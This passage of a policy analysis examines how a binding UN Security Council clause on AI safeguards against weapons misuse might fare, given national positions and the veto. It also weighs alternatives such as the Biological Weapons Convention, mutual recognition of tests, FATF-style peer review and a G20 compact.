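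Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the UN Security Council to start with narrow agreements that all countries could support. Stanciuc (2026), in *Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*, reports that he considered misuse and loss of control serious enough for the Council to address, not just economic or technology ministries. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, besides a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, he proposed ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify each other's commitments, and common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks.

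Common tests would provide much of what the illustrative clause needs to work, because states could compare results and rely on each other's reports. But neither executive is reported to have asked the Council to make refusal training, filters or customer checks compulsory. Companies that already have strong safeguards might gain from such a rule, since their competitors would have to match those safeguards.

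The United States rejected global regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports. He said that Americans' own representatives would legislate for them and that other countries should make their own laws too. He wanted the Council to share good practice and help states build domestic capacity, according to The Indian Express.

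The illustrative clause creates no global regulator and leaves legislation to national parliaments, so it avoids part of this objection. But it would take away a government's freedom to go without a safeguards law. President Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation, and Kratsios warned that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. An American administration with those views would almost certainly still oppose the clause.

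China was more open to common rules but had different priorities. Fu called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He said technology companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

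Fu also promoted open-source AI and accused certain major powers of using monopoly to keep their technological lead. China might therefore support safeguards in principle but resist the paragraph on published weights, or ask for guaranteed access to hosted models in return for accepting it. Its own proposed export controls show that it does not always oppose limits on publication, but under those controls the Chinese government would decide what could be published.

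France made the strongest call for international governance of AI among the permanent members. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight of safeguards and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control of AI.

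In a speech to the UN Security Council, Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, asked for rigorous testing of frontier models and more transparency from developers. He said that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", but he did not ask the Council to make those standards binding (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

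### The veto and later developments

A resolution passes if at least nine of the Council's 15 members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. An abstention does not count as a veto, so if 12 members voted for the clause and the United States, China and Russia all abstained, it would pass and bind all three.

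Supporters need only persuade the United States not to vote against the resolution. They could drop any new committee from the text, leave all testing to national bodies and limit the clause to weapons that American law already forbids. The most effective change would be for Congress to pass a law that met the clause, because the American government could then use the resolution to hold foreign competitors to a standard American companies already had to meet. Without such a law, the United States would have to accept both a new international obligation and a new federal regulation.

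The Council has since adopted one, much softer resolution on digital technology. On 19 October it unanimously passed Resolution 2832 on digital technologies and the protection of children in armed conflict, according to WAM's *UN Security Council urges action against digital abuses targeting children in conflicts* (2026). The resolution asks states to take national measures to protect children from violence that uses these technologies. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the United States, Russia, China and Somalia voiced reservations after voting for it. Governments that hesitate over a request to protect children are likely to be far more critical of a binding duty on their leading AI companies.

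India's position is also mixed. At the November debate its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, called the possible misuse of AI by terrorists and non-state actors "a matter of grave concern", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). He also warned against denying technology to other countries. India would be more likely to support a clause that helped Indian laboratories get verified access than one that only restricted models.

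The Russian draft on AI avoids the veto because it is in the General Assembly, but it would not create binding law. It calls for wider access for developing countries and opposes control of AI by a few states and companies. The Russian technology site CNews names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports 42 abstentions in the committee vote, while EconoTimes reported 47. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. The committee vote suggests that many governments care at least as much about access to AI as about misuse, and a safeguards resolution would have to address both.

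### Routes that avoid a Council vote

For biological weapons, states could rely on Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), which already requires each party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and acquisition of these weapons within its territory or anywhere under its control. If AI models can materially help someone make such a weapon, safeguards are arguably among the measures necessary to prevent it.

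The Convention's parties could agree on that interpretation at their next review conference, which is due by 2027. This would avoid the objection to Council legislation, because the parties have already consented to Article IV. Almost every state is a party, including all five permanent members of the Council. But review conferences work by consensus, so any one government could block the interpretation, even without a formal veto. The Convention also has no inspectorate. It covers biological weapons, where the evidence on AI is strongest, but states would still need other rules for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

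Mutual recognition could begin with two or three governments. Britain, the EU and Japan, for example, could each require independent tests and accept the others' reports. A developer would complete the capability tests once and gain access to all three markets. Since these markets matter to American and Chinese companies, the arrangement could influence developers whose own governments required nothing.

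To keep developers from choosing the most lenient tester, members would need the right to repeat a test and to stop recognising an institute whose reports proved unreliable. A developer could also avoid the rules by staying out of members' markets, and its model could still help someone attack those countries.

Peer review could put pressure on governments that promise safeguards but do not enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation, has done this without a treaty. Experts from other countries assess whether a state has the right laws and whether those laws work in practice. FATF publishes the results and lists countries with serious weaknesses. Banks often treat customers from those countries as riskier, so a listing can cost a government money.

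An AI version would start with the states where frontier developers are based. Reviewers would read the national law, examine a sample of test reports and ask how the regulator had dealt with failed safeguards. If a state did badly, other members could stop accepting its test reports, and its developers would need a second test elsewhere. Unlike reviews under Resolution 1540, these would not require the state's invitation.

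FATF's pressure works because most countries need access to the international banking system. But most countries also want access to American or Chinese AI, so they may hesitate to list either state as non-compliant. A review system that could only criticise smaller countries would have little effect on the models that matter most. Reviews would work better if the EU and other large markets had agreed in advance on the consequences of a poor result.

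Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 is the nearest political opportunity. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, and therefore most of the governments whose cooperation the duty depends on. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four guardrails. Two overlap with the illustrative clause: independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and AI should be "kept out of the hands of bad actors", in the words of the Prime Minister's Office. The other two concern human control over AI and openness about risks and incidents.

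The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Chris Elmore, answering for the British government in Parliament on 27 November, said it would share its full priorities after that summit. Any compact the G20 agreed on would be a political commitment that no court could enforce. The group also works by consensus, so the United States could weaken the text as easily as it could veto a resolution.

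A compact limited to testing would still be worth having. Kratsios told the Council that the United States had already engaged its leading developers on testing new capabilities, so it could accept a common testing method more easily than a duty to regulate. Governments could immediately use the method in mutual recognition agreements and peer reviews. If a later American government dropped its opposition to a resolution, the Council could refer to tests that states were already using.
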